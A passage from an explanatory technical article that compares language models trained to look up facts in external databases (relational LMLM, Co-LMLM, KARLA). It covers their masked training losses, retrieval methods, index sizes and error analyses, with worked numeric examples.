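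The checks do not catch facts that GPT-5 mini adds. The YAGO instructions encouraged it to add general knowledge so that the text would read naturally. The sample paragraph about the film director Giuseppe Tornatore takes his birthplace, Bagheria, from the database, then adds that it is a small town in Sicily and that he made *Cinema Paradiso*. Neither addition is marked, so fine-tuning trains the model to predict both. The PrimeKG instructions forbid unsupported facts, but their sample paragraph still explains how the drug acetazolamide lowers pressure in the eye, which is not among the facts supplied. These unmarked facts matter little for KARLA, whose models already have many facts in their weights.

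KARLA's database exists before the text, so mistakes by GPT-5 mini cannot get into it. In the Cornell databases, whatever the annotators mark becomes an entry, including their mistakes. The drawback of KARLA's approach is its fixed list of relations. Its models can query entities they have never seen, but adding a relation requires more training.

### How many facts to offload

The relational LMLM's annotator marks every fact it can find, including many that a model could easily learn or guess. Zhao and colleagues suspected this might be too many, because offloading common knowledge could weaken the model's general abilities. They tested this by training models that offloaded different shares of the facts.

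To decide which facts to offload first, they ranked them by how much a lookup lowered the loss on the next five tokens. The same comparison separated Elsa van Dien's thesis supervisor from the location of Kagoshima District. For half of the facts, the lookup lowered the loss by at least 1.25 per token. A drop of 1.25 makes the right tokens about 3.5 times more likely. For a tenth of the facts, the drop was below 0.13, so the lookup hardly helped.

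A model with 25 percent offloading kept the lookups for the top quarter of this ranking, and the other facts went back to being ordinary text. The table shows the results for the model with 176 million parameters. (The paper labels the perplexity column as a log-likelihood, but its first and last values match the perplexities given elsewhere for the same model.)

| Facts offloaded | Smallest loss gap included | Perplexity | FactScore |
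|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 8.50 | 10.1 |
| 25% | 2.24 | 7.71 | 17.2 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 7.43 | 26.1 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 7.19 | 27.1 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 6.98 | 29.2 |
| 100% | all facts | 6.70 | 30.6 |

Both measures improved at every step. FactScore rose 20.5 points in total, 16 of them from offloading the first half of the facts. The later steps are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Zhao and colleagues tested on only 100 biographies, and even with 183, Feldman and colleagues had a margin of error of about two points either way for their rebuilt relational LMLM. Lookups make the text longer, so training on one H100 graphics processor took 2.5 days with a quarter of the facts offloaded and 4.3 days with 90 percent.

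Offloading did no visible damage to language understanding. On five multiple-choice tests of common sense and simple science, the model without lookups averaged 36.7 percent, and the model with every fact offloaded averaged 37.2 percent. Random guessing would score 30.7 percent, so the scores had little room to fall. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle the question with models this small.

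The experiment supports offloading as many triples as possible in a small model trained on Wikipedia. A larger model could readily learn the easy facts, and each unnecessary lookup would still slow it down. Co-LMLM instructs its annotators to mark facts more cautiously, but they still mark more of Wikipedia than the relational LMLM's annotators do. Feldman and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with different shares of their own spans offloaded.

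### Knowledge that fits neither triples nor spans

Triples are poorly suited to facts with more than two parts. The sale of a house involves a seller, a buyer, a price and a date, and splitting it into triples can lose the connection between these details, as happened with Havering Council. Spans can hold somewhat more. One of Co-LMLM's sample annotations marks a whole phrase about the writer Darcy Frey, who "spent nine months with the Abraham Lincoln High School basketball team", a fact that no standard relation would cover.

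Explanations and methods are harder to move into a database. The instructions for Gemini include a textbook passage that introduces vector spaces, and the correct annotation marks only the words "Functional Analysis", the name of a field that uses spaces of infinite dimension. The explanation of what a vector space is and how to work with one remains ordinary text, so the model has to learn it in its weights. The same is true of an explanation of why a war began, because no short answer can replace it.

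Zhao and colleagues considered storing questions and answers instead of triples, which would allow longer and more varied entries, but worried that the annotator would make up facts when writing the answers. Co-LMLM avoids this by storing only words copied from the source, but an entry can then contain only what some document states in one place. If no document gives the number of rivers that cross a border, the database has no entry for it, even if it has one for every river. The model would have to look up each river and count them.

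## Training the model to ask instead of remember

Once the training text contains lookups, most of the training is ordinary next-token prediction. The relational LMLM changes only which tokens count toward the loss. Co-LMLM makes the same change and adds a second loss that trains the model to search. KARLA applies a similar masked loss to an already trained model. None of the three has to search a database during training, because the training text contains the answers.

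### The masked loss

Zhao and colleagues add four markers to the model's vocabulary. They open a lookup, separate the entity from the relation, request the value and close the lookup. The masked loss is the usual training loss with an extra factor, $m_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

This factor is 0 for the value tokens and the closing marker, and 1 for every other token, so training never penalizes the model for predicting a value badly. The value stays in the text, and the model can still use it to predict the tokens that follow. The closing marker has a factor of 0 because the software inserts it along with the value, so the model never has to generate it.

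The table continues the Napoleon sentence after "Napoleon was born on". The probabilities are made up, and the table leaves out the commas.

| Text | Role | Counts toward the loss? | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | Starts the lookup | Yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Napoleon | Entity | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Separator | Divides entity from relation | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Birth | Relation | Yes | 0.85 | 0.16 |
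| Date | Relation | Yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Request marker | Tells the software to search | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| August 15 1769 | Value from the database | No | – | – |
| Closing marker | Ends the lookup | No | – | – |
| August | Restated date | Yes | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 15 | Restated date | Yes | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1769 | Restated date | Yes | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The losses on the lookup model's nine tokens add up to 0.63. The query is easy to write because "Napoleon" is already in the sentence and "born on" points to a birth date. A standard model predicts the date right after "born on". Suppose it gives "August" a probability of 0.10, "15" a probability of 0.05 and "1769" a probability of 0.02. Its loss on the date is about 9.2, even though it predicts only three tokens.

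If the standard model has memorised the date and gives each of the three tokens a probability of 0.95, its loss drops to 0.15, which is lower than the lookup model's. A lookup thus lowers the loss a lot on facts the standard model hasn't memorised and raises it slightly on those it has. Zhao and colleagues found that the loss was clearly lower overall with lookups. Their 382-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 6.1, compared with 7.7 for the standard model, with the query tokens counted and the correct values supplied.

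If the value tokens also counted toward the loss, the lookup model would have to predict the date before reading it, which would add about 9.2 to its loss. The model could reduce that only by memorising the date, so training would encourage it to store the date in its weights despite the lookup.

### Copying the date

The restated date does count toward the loss, and the model can predict it either by memorising Napoleon's birthday or by copying the date from a few tokens earlier. Copying works for every fact in the corpus, including facts that appear only once, while memorising the birthday helps only with Napoleon. Every lookup the model reads therefore gives it practice in copying. Once it copies reliably, the restated date has a loss of only about 0.07 in the example, so memorising the date could lower the loss very little.

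The masked loss removes an incentive to memorise, but the model can still memorise some facts. Early in training, before it has learned to copy, it can store traces of the restated dates in its weights. The text around a lookup can also contain facts. In an article about the American politician Joseph Avellone, the annotator marked the name of a company he ran, Veritas Medicine. The words before it, "worked as CEO of biomedical company", are ordinary text, so the model trains on the fact that he was a chief executive. Measuring how much a model has memorised requires experiments on the finished model.

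Masking does not seem to interfere with learning the rest of the text. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on profiles of invented authors, once with the masked loss and once with the standard loss. They found no significant difference in how well the two versions learned entities, relations and ordinary text.

### Toolformer and search agents

The relational LMLM takes the idea of lookups within the text from Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, who had a model insert its own tool calls. They started with GPT-J, a finished model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it five tools, including a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system. The training text came about as follows:

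1. GPT-J read a passage along with a few handwritten examples, and proposed calls at the positions where it gave the call marker a high probability.
2. Software ran each call and recorded the result.
3. The software measured how much the result helped GPT-J predict the words that followed, and discarded calls that helped too little.
4. Schick and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls.

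The third step keeps a call only if

$$\min(L_{\text{no call}},\ L_{\text{call without result}}) - L_{\text{call with result}} \geq \tau_f$$

where $L$ is the loss on the next five tokens, weighted most heavily toward the first, and $\tau_f$ is a threshold that the researchers chose for each tool. One sentence in the paper states that *The New England Journal of Medicine* is a registered trademark of "the MMS". Before those letters, the model asks who publishes the journal and receives "Massachusetts Medical Society", which makes the abbreviation much easier to predict.

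This filter favours facts that the model has not memorised. If GPT-J already gives each token of Napoleon's birthday a probability of 0.95, a lookup can lower the weighted loss by at most 0.05. Schick and colleagues' lowest listed threshold is 0.5, so the filter would discard the call and the model would keep answering from its weights. For the model to get the birthday from the database instead, the training text needs a lookup where the date appears, even though the date is easy to learn.

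Toolformer also uses the ordinary loss for fine-tuning, which includes the text the tools return and so trains the model to predict their answers. Its question-answering tool is itself a language model that retrieves documents, so an answer can't be corrected by editing a single row. Even after fine-tuning, the model used its tools too rarely, so Schick and colleagues let it start a call whenever the call marker was among its ten most likely next tokens, rather than only when it was the most likely.

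Masking has since become common in training models to use search engines. These models often learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good final answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends computing the loss only on text the model wrote. In *Search-R1* (2025), masking the retrieved text made training more stable and improved results for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 36.1 on seven question-answering tests with masking and 34.5 without it.

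These projects mask search results to avoid training the model on text it has no control over. They start with models that have already memorised many facts, and masking doesn't remove those facts. To keep a fact out of the weights, masking has to begin before the model learns it.

### How Co-LMLM learns to search

Feldman and colleagues also use the masked loss, but their model searches with a hidden state instead of a query in words. After "Napoleon was born on", the model writes a single opening marker. The software searches with the model's hidden state at that marker, the list of numbers from which the model would normally predict the next token. The returned date and a closing marker come next, followed by the date again in the sentence's own wording. The loss includes the opening marker and the restated date, but not the returned date or the closing marker.

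This loss trains the model to start a lookup at the right place, but not to produce a vector that finds the right fact. Feldman and colleagues therefore add a second loss based on the questions their annotators wrote for each fact. The model reads the question "When was Napoleon born?" with a special marker at the end, and its hidden state at that marker represents the question. Training pulls the vector from the Napoleon sentence toward this question's vector and pushes it away from the vectors of other questions.

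For fact $i$ in a batch of $B$ facts, let $s_{ik}$ be the similarity between the vector at its lookup and the vector of question $k$, so that $s_{ii}$ belongs to the matching question. The second loss, known as InfoNCE, is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i1}/\tau} + e^{s_{i2}/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_{iB}/\tau}}$$

The similarity is the dot product of the two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1 because the model scales every vector to length 1. The fraction is the right question's share of the total over all questions in the batch, and the loss is small when that share is close to 1. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.07, magnifies differences in similarity. Feldman and colleagues also compute the loss in the other direction, matching each question to its own lookup, and average the two.

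Suppose a batch has three facts with these made-up similarities:

| Lookup | When was Napoleon born? | Where was Napoleon born? | When was the Battle of Gettysburg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon's birth date | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Napoleon's birthplace | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Date of Gettysburg | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Dividing the similarities in the first row by 0.07 and taking exponentials gives the three questions shares of 80.5, 19.3 and 0.3 percent. The loss for this lookup is −log 0.805, or 0.22. With a temperature of 1, the shares would be 39, 35 and 26 percent, so the right question would be only slightly ahead. The Gettysburg lookup has a loss of only 0.002 because neither of the other questions resembles it. Training therefore concentrates on the two Napoleon facts, which the model still confuses. If the similarity of 0.50 falls to 0.20, the loss in the first row drops to 0.007.

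Averaged over all three facts and both directions, the loss is 0.084. It enters the joint loss with a weight of 0.25:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the masked next-token loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ is the average InfoNCE loss. Both losses train the same weights, so a single model writes the text and produces the search vectors. The toy batch adds 0.021 to the total. A real batch has 128 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, so InfoNCE compares each lookup with many more questions.

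The finished database stores the vectors that the model computes at the lookups in the source documents, not the question vectors. But if two articles mention Napoleon's birthday, training pulls both lookups toward nearly the same question and so toward each other. A lookup in a new text can then find the entry from either article. The formula is less suitable when both articles are in the same batch, because it treats the second article's question as a wrong match for the first article's lookup.

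Using the model's own vectors also ties the database to one version of the model. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states, so the stored vectors may no longer match new queries. Feldman and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt the database after fine-tuning. The relational LMLM avoids this problem because it compares queries with the database using a separate embedding model, which fine-tuning does not change.

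### KARLA's training recipe

Crespin and colleagues start with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and leave the original weights unchanged. They add a LoRA adapter, which gives each large weight matrix $W$ a correction made from two small matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is 64 and the scaling factor $\alpha$ is 128. For a $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ matrix, $B$ is $1{,}024 \times 64$ and $A$ is $64 \times 1{,}024$. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, an eighth as many as the original matrix. Adapters of rank 16 and 32 produced less accurate queries.

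The vector for each relation's token starts as the average of the vectors for the pieces of the relation's name, so "birth place" begins with some of its ordinary meaning. Crespin and colleagues also trained a version that writes relations in ordinary words. This version learned slightly faster and reached similar accuracy on their test text. But on PopQA, 4 to 11 percent of its queries named a relation that is not in the database, which cannot happen when each relation is a single token. Even so, the two versions' rates of correct answers differed by at most 2.6 percentage points.

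To look up Giuseppe Tornatore's birthplace, KARLA writes the token for that relation and then his name. The lookup returns the birthplace and a short description, and the masked loss excludes both. KARLA's training text uses the returned value as part of the sentence, whereas the Cornell training text repeats the value after the lookup and counts the repetition toward the loss. KARLA therefore doesn't have to learn to copy the value, and its training text contains no repeated value to memorise.

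The exceptions are the tenth of lookups in which a failure marker replaces the value. If the missing value then follows as ordinary text, it counts toward the loss, and fine-tuning teaches the model some of the facts it is supposed to look up. When the relational LMLM's software finds no match, it inserts the word "unknown", and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not trained the model to handle this. They suggest using reinforcement learning to teach it to check its queries and try again.

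With at least 1,000 examples per relation, the four models wrote the correct name and relation in 87 to 91 percent of YAGO lookups and 92 to 97 percent of PrimeKG lookups, on entities not in their training text. On YAGO, the models got the name right more than 99 percent of the time, so nearly all the errors were wrong relations. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because more than one relation can fit the same sentence. The largest model did no better than the one with 4 billion parameters.

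Fine-tuning on text with queries also made the models worse at predicting text without lookups. On plain versions of the test paragraphs, the smallest KARLA model had a perplexity of 11.2, compared with 8.8 for the same Qwen3 model fine-tuned on the text without queries. This is probably because KARLA predicts a query where the plain text states the fact.

### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

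Fine-tuning takes far less compute. Crespin and colleagues made three training passes through nine-tenths of KARLA's YAGO paragraphs, about 25 million tokens in total, excluding the queries. They trained each model on one graphics processor. Training the relational LMLM took eight passes through 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, about a thousand times as much text.

Lookups also make training from scratch take more time and computation. The 382-million-parameter model took 8.7 days to train on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 4.8 days for the standard model. Including the one-time annotation of Wikipedia, it required about 3.2 times as many arithmetic operations.

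A fine-tuned model also keeps the language skills it learned from much broader training. On the five multiple-choice tests of common sense and simple science, the 382-million-parameter relational LMLM averaged 37.8 percent. OpenAI's older GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on more varied text, averaged 44.2 percent. The standard model trained on the same Wikipedia text as the LMLM scored 37.7 percent, so offloading does not explain the gap.

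KARLA answers factual questions more accurately than the relational LMLM, and Crespin and colleagues name inherited language skills as one likely reason. But KARLA also has a cleaner database and a fixed list of relations, and no experiment separates the effects of these advantages.

The main drawback of fine-tuning is that the old facts remain in the model's weights. When every lookup failed, the 8-billion-parameter KARLA model still answered 27.2 percent of the PopQA questions correctly, compared with 27.3 percent for the original Qwen3 model.

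Fine-tuning can keep facts out of a model's weights if those facts are new to the model. Zhao and colleagues first trained an existing 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write lookups, using 9,800 passages of annotated Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it with the masked loss on profiles of invented authors. The model could not have known these authors beforehand, though it kept whatever it had already memorised about real people. An organisation could use the same approach for private records that were not in the original training data, without training a model from scratch.

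## What happens during a lookup

The relational LMLM, KARLA and Co-LMLM all pause while software searches the database and inserts the result. They differ in what the query consists of, which affects how the software searches, how long a lookup takes and which mistakes are likely.

### One lookup in each system

Suppose the relational LMLM has written the query "Napoleon, Birthday". The software turns the query into an embedding with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open model for comparing sentences. It then compares this embedding with those of the stored triples using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, the entry "Napoleon, Birth Date" is closer to this query than "Napoleon, Mother" or "Mozart, Birth Date", so the software inserts the date from that entry. If no entry has a similarity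 of at least 0.6, the software inserts "unknown".

KARLA needs more steps because it links every name to one particular entity in the database. Before the model writes anything, the software replaces each name in the prompt with the database's standard name for that entity and a short description. Once the model has written its query for Giuseppe Tornatore's birthplace, the search goes as follows:

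1. The software uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to find the ten entities whose embeddings are closest to the name.
2. A separate Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reads the surrounding text and chooses one of the ten.
3. The software fetches the value stored under exactly that entity and relation, and inserts "Bagheria" with its description.

Only the name needs approximate matching here. The relation comes from a fixed list, so a query for a birthplace can't return a birth date. If the database has no value for that entity and relation, the software inserts the failure marker.

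Co-LMLM writes only an opening marker. The software reads the model's hidden state at that marker and inserts the text whose stored vector is closest, if the similarity is at least 0.7. Feldman and colleagues asked the 360-million-parameter model who wrote the book *Smoke*. It started a lookup immediately, received "Lisa Unger" and began its answer with her name. Another lookup returned "author of contemporary fiction", which the model reworded as "contemporary fiction author".

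The hidden state can reflect everything in the text so far, whereas a written query contains only a name and a relation. But people can't read a vector, so an operator who investigates a wrong answer from Co-LMLM can see the result and its source document but has to guess what the model was searching for. With the relational LMLM or KARLA, the operator can see both the request and the result.

### When the closest entry is the wrong one

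The relational LMLM's approximate matching also lets through entries that don't answer the query. Zhao and colleagues include a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura written by their 382-million-parameter model. One query was for the year he joined a club, and the software inserted the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale". Another was for the manager under whom he became a regular player, and the result was "Japan national team". Both matches must have passed the 0.6 cut-off, probably because the queries and the entries both contained Itakura's name.

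The model continued as if it had received suitable answers. It wrote that Itakura joined the club in 2013 and became a regular under Shinji Ono, although neither the year nor the manager was in the lookup result. A successful lookup next to a claim therefore doesn't prove that the claim came from the database. To check, the software or a reader has to compare the inserted value with the sentence that follows.

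Zhao and colleagues also tried allowing only queries that exist in the database. They arranged the stored queries in a prefix tree, which lists the tokens that can follow each partial query. After "Napoleon, Birth", the tree might allow "Date" and "Place" but not "day". This guarantees a match, but it lowered the 382-million-parameter model's FactScore from 31.9 to 23.5. Most of the loss came from a penalty for very short biographies. Without that penalty, the gap was 1.4 points for this model but still 8.5 points for the 176-million-parameter model. They think the database was too small for this method, since the tree can force the model into a query that doesn't fit its sentence.

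Feldman and colleagues trained another model, LMLM-Asker, on the same annotated text as Co-LMLM to compare vectors with written queries. LMLM-Asker writes a question in ordinary English before each fact, and a separate embedding model turns the question into a vector. It answered 43.2 percent of the PopQA questions correctly, compared with 50.6 percent for Co-LMLM. On SimpleQA Verified, LMLM-Asker scored 7.5 percent and Co-LMLM scored 21.7 percent.

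Feldman and colleagues conclude that vector queries work better. But their experiment changed both the form of the query and how the vectors were trained. LMLM-Asker uses a general-purpose embedding model, while Co-LMLM's training adjusts its vectors for this particular search. Some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from leaving out the words. The comparison would be fairer if LMLM-Asker used an embedding model fine-tuned on the annotators' questions.

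### When nothing matches

The search always finds a closest entry, even if it is irrelevant, so the software needs a similarity cut-off to recognise a failed search. A higher cut-off rejects more wrong entries, but also more correct ones with unusual wording. The cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7 are not comparable because they apply to vectors from different models.

After a failed search, the software can stop the model, insert a word such as "unknown", or let the model answer from its weights. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain's customer service agent, which should not be able to answer questions about prescription medicine. If somebody asks about a drug, the search finds nothing, and the software can replace the answer with a refusal. If the model answers from its weights instead, the answer looks like any other, so the customer can't tell whether it is a remembered fact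 or an invention.

When the database has no answer and the model falls back on its weights, KARLA's failure marker shows exactly where this happened, so the software could flag the words that follow. In KARLA's test paragraphs, 22 percent of the tokens came from the database when it was YAGO and 13 percent when it was PrimeKG. The remaining tokens include grammar and connecting words, as well as any facts the text states without a lookup.

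The published test scores include some answers from the weights. Co-LMLM continues writing from its weights whenever its best match scores below 0.7. When a search fails, the relational LMLM receives "unknown" if it is writing a biography, but on T-REx, Zhao and colleagues let it complete the statement normally. They reason that the missing word may be common knowledge that the database was never meant to contain.

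A failed search is also the only kind of error the software can detect this way. If the model never starts a lookup, the software records nothing, and if the search returns the wrong entry, the software records a success.

### Time per lookup

Feldman and colleagues timed how long Co-LMLM and LMLM-Asker take to form a query at about 1,500 places where a text states a fact. LMLM-Asker took 28.6 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent writing a question of about 13 tokens. Co-LMLM took 2.2 milliseconds because it needs only one pass through the model to produce the vector.

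These figures leave out the database search, whose speed depends mainly on whether the index is in a graphics processor's memory or an ordinary processor's. They also leave out fixed software overhead, which can take much longer than the computation itself. Encoding one written question took about 46 milliseconds, of which 45 were overhead. Encoding 32 questions together took the same time, so a busy server could share this overhead among many users. The thirteenfold difference therefore applies only to the models' own computation, and a user would notice a smaller difference.

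Written questions also stay in the text the model has to process. Twenty lookups, each with a 13-token question and one extra marker, make LMLM-Asker's text 280 tokens longer than Co-LMLM's.

Zhao and colleagues timed the whole process for the relational LMLM, including the search. The 382-million-parameter model, which they had not tried to make faster, took 21.08 milliseconds per token, compared with 9.53 for the standard model. KARLA saves time by writing each relation as a single token, but with its smallest model, choosing the entity may well take longer than writing the query.

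### The size of the index

Each entry in Co-LMLM's database has a vector of 960 numbers in the 360-million-parameter version. At 32 bits per number, the vectors for 240 million entries would take up about 920 gigabytes. Feldman and colleagues compress them with Faiss, an open-source library for searching vectors. It divides each vector into 240 groups of four numbers and replaces each group with a one-byte code for the most similar of 256 standard patterns. Each vector then takes up 240 bytes:

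$$240 \text{ million} \times 240 \text{ bytes} \approx 58 \text{ GB}$$

The database that adds web pages uses only 96 bytes per vector so that the index fits in memory. The sizes in the table are calculated from the published settings. The rebuilt relational LMLM has smaller vectors because its embedding model produces only 512 numbers per vector.

| Database | Entries | Bytes per vector | Compressed vectors |
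|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt relational LMLM, Wikipedia | 145 million | 128 | 19 GB |
| Co-LMLM, Wikipedia | 240 million | 240 | 58 GB |
| Co-LMLM, Wikipedia and web pages | 2.2 billion | 96 | 211 GB |

The 360-million-parameter model occupies about 0.7 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Its Wikipedia index is 80 times larger, and the index with web pages is nearly 300 times larger. These index sizes include only the compressed vectors, not the text of the entries, the links to source documents or the rest of the index.

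A 29-billion-parameter model would fit in the same 58 gigabytes. The comparison is slightly unfair to the database, because an ordinary model uses most or all of its weights for every token, while a search reads only a small part of the index. Faiss sorts the vectors into 65,536 clusters, each with about 3,700 Wikipedia entries on average, and searches only the clusters closest to the query. The index can therefore be stored in cheaper memory than the model. Even so, a small model with a large database needs a server, which limits its use on phones and other small devices.

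Compression and clustering can both make the search miss the closest entry. Some of Co-LMLM's errors may occur because the index was compressed to fit into memory, but Feldman and colleagues did not examine in detail how many wrong results compression causes.

### Where lookups go wrong

Feldman and colleagues examined 100 random PopQA questions to find out why Co-LMLM gets answers wrong. They used the 360-million-parameter model trained on both Wikipedia and web pages, which answered 55 of the questions correctly. The 45 errors fell into three groups:

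| Error | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong retrieval | 32 | The model started a lookup where the answer belonged, but no result contained the answer |
| Missing or misdirected lookup | 12 | The model never searched for the fact in question |
| Misused result | 1 | A result contained the answer, but the model failed to state it |

The model had more trouble finding the right entry than using it. When a lookup returned a correct result, the model nearly always used it, so it had learned to copy in training.

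Some retrievals are counted as wrong because the question is ambiguous. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model looked up the author at the right point and answered Bob Woodward. PopQA expects Jonathan Kellerman, but at least five books have this title and the question gives no way to tell which one is meant, so a larger index or a better search would not help.

In other cases the search matched the wrong meaning. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, Co-LMLM should have retrieved Hossein Shahabi. It instead retrieved the name of a cinematographer, Philip Tannura, and went on to describe an American photographic magazine. Feldman and colleagues could not always confirm that the right answer was in the database, so a wrong retrieval can also mean that the annotators missed the fact or that it was missing from the source text.

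Zhao and colleagues similarly checked 50 T-REx lookups by the relational LMLM and found 32 exact matches. In nine cases, the incomplete statement gave too little context to form the right query. The database had no entry for five others, three had an ambiguous entity or relation, and one matched several entries. Missing entries were less common than unclear queries in this sample, but 50 examples are too few to rank the causes confidently.

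### Forcing the model to look things up

The 12 missing or misdirected lookups have a different cause. When asked for the screenwriter of the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, Co-LMLM looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup right after the question, the search returned the correct name, Luther Reed. Forcing a lookup also corrected five of the other 11 answers.

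To force a lookup, the software adds an opening marker to the end of the prompt and searches with the hidden state at that point. This changes only when the lookup happens, since the model still determines what the query contains. If the best match scores below 0.7, the software removes the marker and temporarily prevents the model from writing another.

Across all 1,399 PopQA questions, forced lookups corrected 101 wrong answers and spoiled 63 correct ones, raising accuracy from 50.6 to 53.3 percent. The same model improved from 36.9 to 43.3 percent on TriviaQA and from 21.7 to 27.6 percent on SimpleQA Verified. A forced search may spoil an answer because the search comes too early. If the model first writes "The author of the book is", those words become part of the hidden state and can make the query more specific.

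The relational LMLM also needed help to start lookups. For the biographies, Zhao and colleagues added 5.0 to the score of the opening marker before the model chose each token. This multiplies the marker's odds by about 148, which raises a 1 percent probability to about 60 percent. On T-REx, they forced a lookup at the missing word. Their T-REx scores therefore benefit from help that Co-LMLM's main scores do not, which is another reason not to compare the two papers' figures directly.

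### Some knowledge is needed to ask

Nearly all of KARLA's wrong queries on YAGO have the wrong relation. On PrimeKG, which has far fewer relations, the models chose the right one 95 to 98 percent of the time. PrimeKG's biomedical names were harder for the models to write than YAGO's, and the smallest model got 3 percent of them wrong.

Crespin and colleagues tested how much KARLA depends on its short descriptions of entities by removing them from the prompt. The table shows the effect on PopQA and, for comparison, how accurate the models' relations were on the YAGO test paragraphs.

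| KARLA model | Correct relation, YAGO | PopQA with descriptions | PopQA without | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 87.2% | 78.6% | 56.0% | 22.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 89.9% | 79.0% | 65.8% | 13.2 |
| 4 billion | 91.2% | 80.9% | 67.0% | 13.9 |
| 8 billion | 88.1% | 80.6% | 66.4% | 14.2 |

The smallest model lost the most, as one would expect if larger models store more facts about the entities in their weights. But the loss did not shrink further above 1.7 billion parameters, perhaps because even the 8-billion-parameter model stores few facts about the obscure entities in PopQA.

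Descriptions mattered even more for biographies. Without them, the smallest model's FactScore fell from 53.0 to 24.5, only slightly above the 23.2 it scored when every lookup failed. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 57.3 to 38.7, compared with 35.9 when every lookup failed. Most of KARLA's benefit from its database in long texts therefore depends on a phrase that tells the model who the person is.

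Crespin and colleagues conclude that the model needs this context to plan useful lookups. That is probably right, but a description can also contain facts. If it identifies someone as an Italian film director, the model can state the person's nationality and occupation without a lookup. Removing the description takes away those facts as well as the guidance. A test with descriptions that give only the type of entity, such as "person" or "film", would separate the two effects.

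The descriptions also work only if the software has identified the right entity. PopQA does not test this well, because Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names in the questions with the full titles of Wikipedia articles. When they skipped the 1.7-billion-parameter model and took the closest entity, accuracy changed by only about one point. They expect skipping the model to matter much more with ordinary text. The *Rage* example supports this, since KARLA's version of the question would have specified which book it meant.

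### Facts with several values

Many relations have more than one correct value. Elvis Presley won several awards, for example, and KARLA picks one at random, such as a Grammy. One example is usually enough for a sentence in a biography, but not for answering a question about all his awards. If someone had won four awards and each lookup picked one independently, it would take about eight lookups on average to see them all, and nothing would indicate that the list was complete.

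The relational LMLM can store a list as a single value. In the example given to its annotators, Beyoncé's occupation is "singer, songwriter, record producer, actress", so one lookup returns all four. But if another article mentions only that she is a singer, the database may also have an entry that says only "singer", and the software inserts whichever entry matches best.

Co-LMLM's annotators also mark a list as one span. The example in their instructions is a pair of tributaries, the Disang and the Dikhou. Co-LMLM can return the complete list if a document states it in one place, but the closest match could instead come from a document with only one of the names.

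### Questions that need several lookups

To say where the director of *Cinema Paradiso* was born, a model has to look up the director, Giuseppe Tornatore, and then his birthplace, Bagheria. The second query depends on the first result, so a mistake in the first lookup usually makes the answer wrong. KARLA's 4-billion-parameter model wrote 91 percent of its YAGO queries correctly. If errors were independent, it would get two queries in a row right 83 percent of the time and three in a row 75 percent. Crespin and colleagues leave questions that need several lookups to future work.

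Zhao and colleagues trained the relational LMLM to chain lookups, using 5,334 examples from MQuAKE-Remastered, a test whose questions each require several facts. They then altered facts in the database and asked 1,000 new questions, and the 382-million-parameter model answered 69.6 percent correctly. The best earlier method in their comparison, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 61.8 percent. The database was the test's own set of facts, so every answer was available. Results would probably be lower with a database extracted from Wikipedia, because such a database has gaps and errors.

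Models can probably combine facts in the text more easily than facts in their weights. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three much larger models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 irrelevant chains of facts, the models combined up to three of them correctly at least 94 percent of the time. When they had to recall the facts from their weights, they combined two correctly only 37 to 64 percent of the time, even though they knew each fact separately. Long chains were difficult in both cases. With six facts in the prompt, Kimi was correct 29 percent of the time, and the other two models did no better than chance.

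A chain of lookups places each intermediate answer in the text, which makes the task easier than combining all the facts in one step. Once "Giuseppe Tornatore" appears after the first lookup, the model needs only his birthplace. However, *ImplicitHop* does not test whether a model can choose these queries itself, and KARLA makes most of its mistakes when choosing them.

Fetching only the relevant facts also improves accuracy. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a model on 19 questions, each of which required two facts from a store of 500 about drugs. For example, one question was about the potency of a drug identified only by the two proteins it blocks. The model answered 15 questions correctly when the system fetched the facts for each step, and six when the prompt contained all 500. The difference is large, though 19 questions are too few to measure it precisely.

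Larger models can also plan a chain of lookups in words. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) includes instructions that make a model write down what it has found, what is still missing and why the next search will help. Other instructions have it split the question into smaller ones and answer them in turn. The Cornell models had no general training in following instructions, so they would need examples of such plans in their training text.

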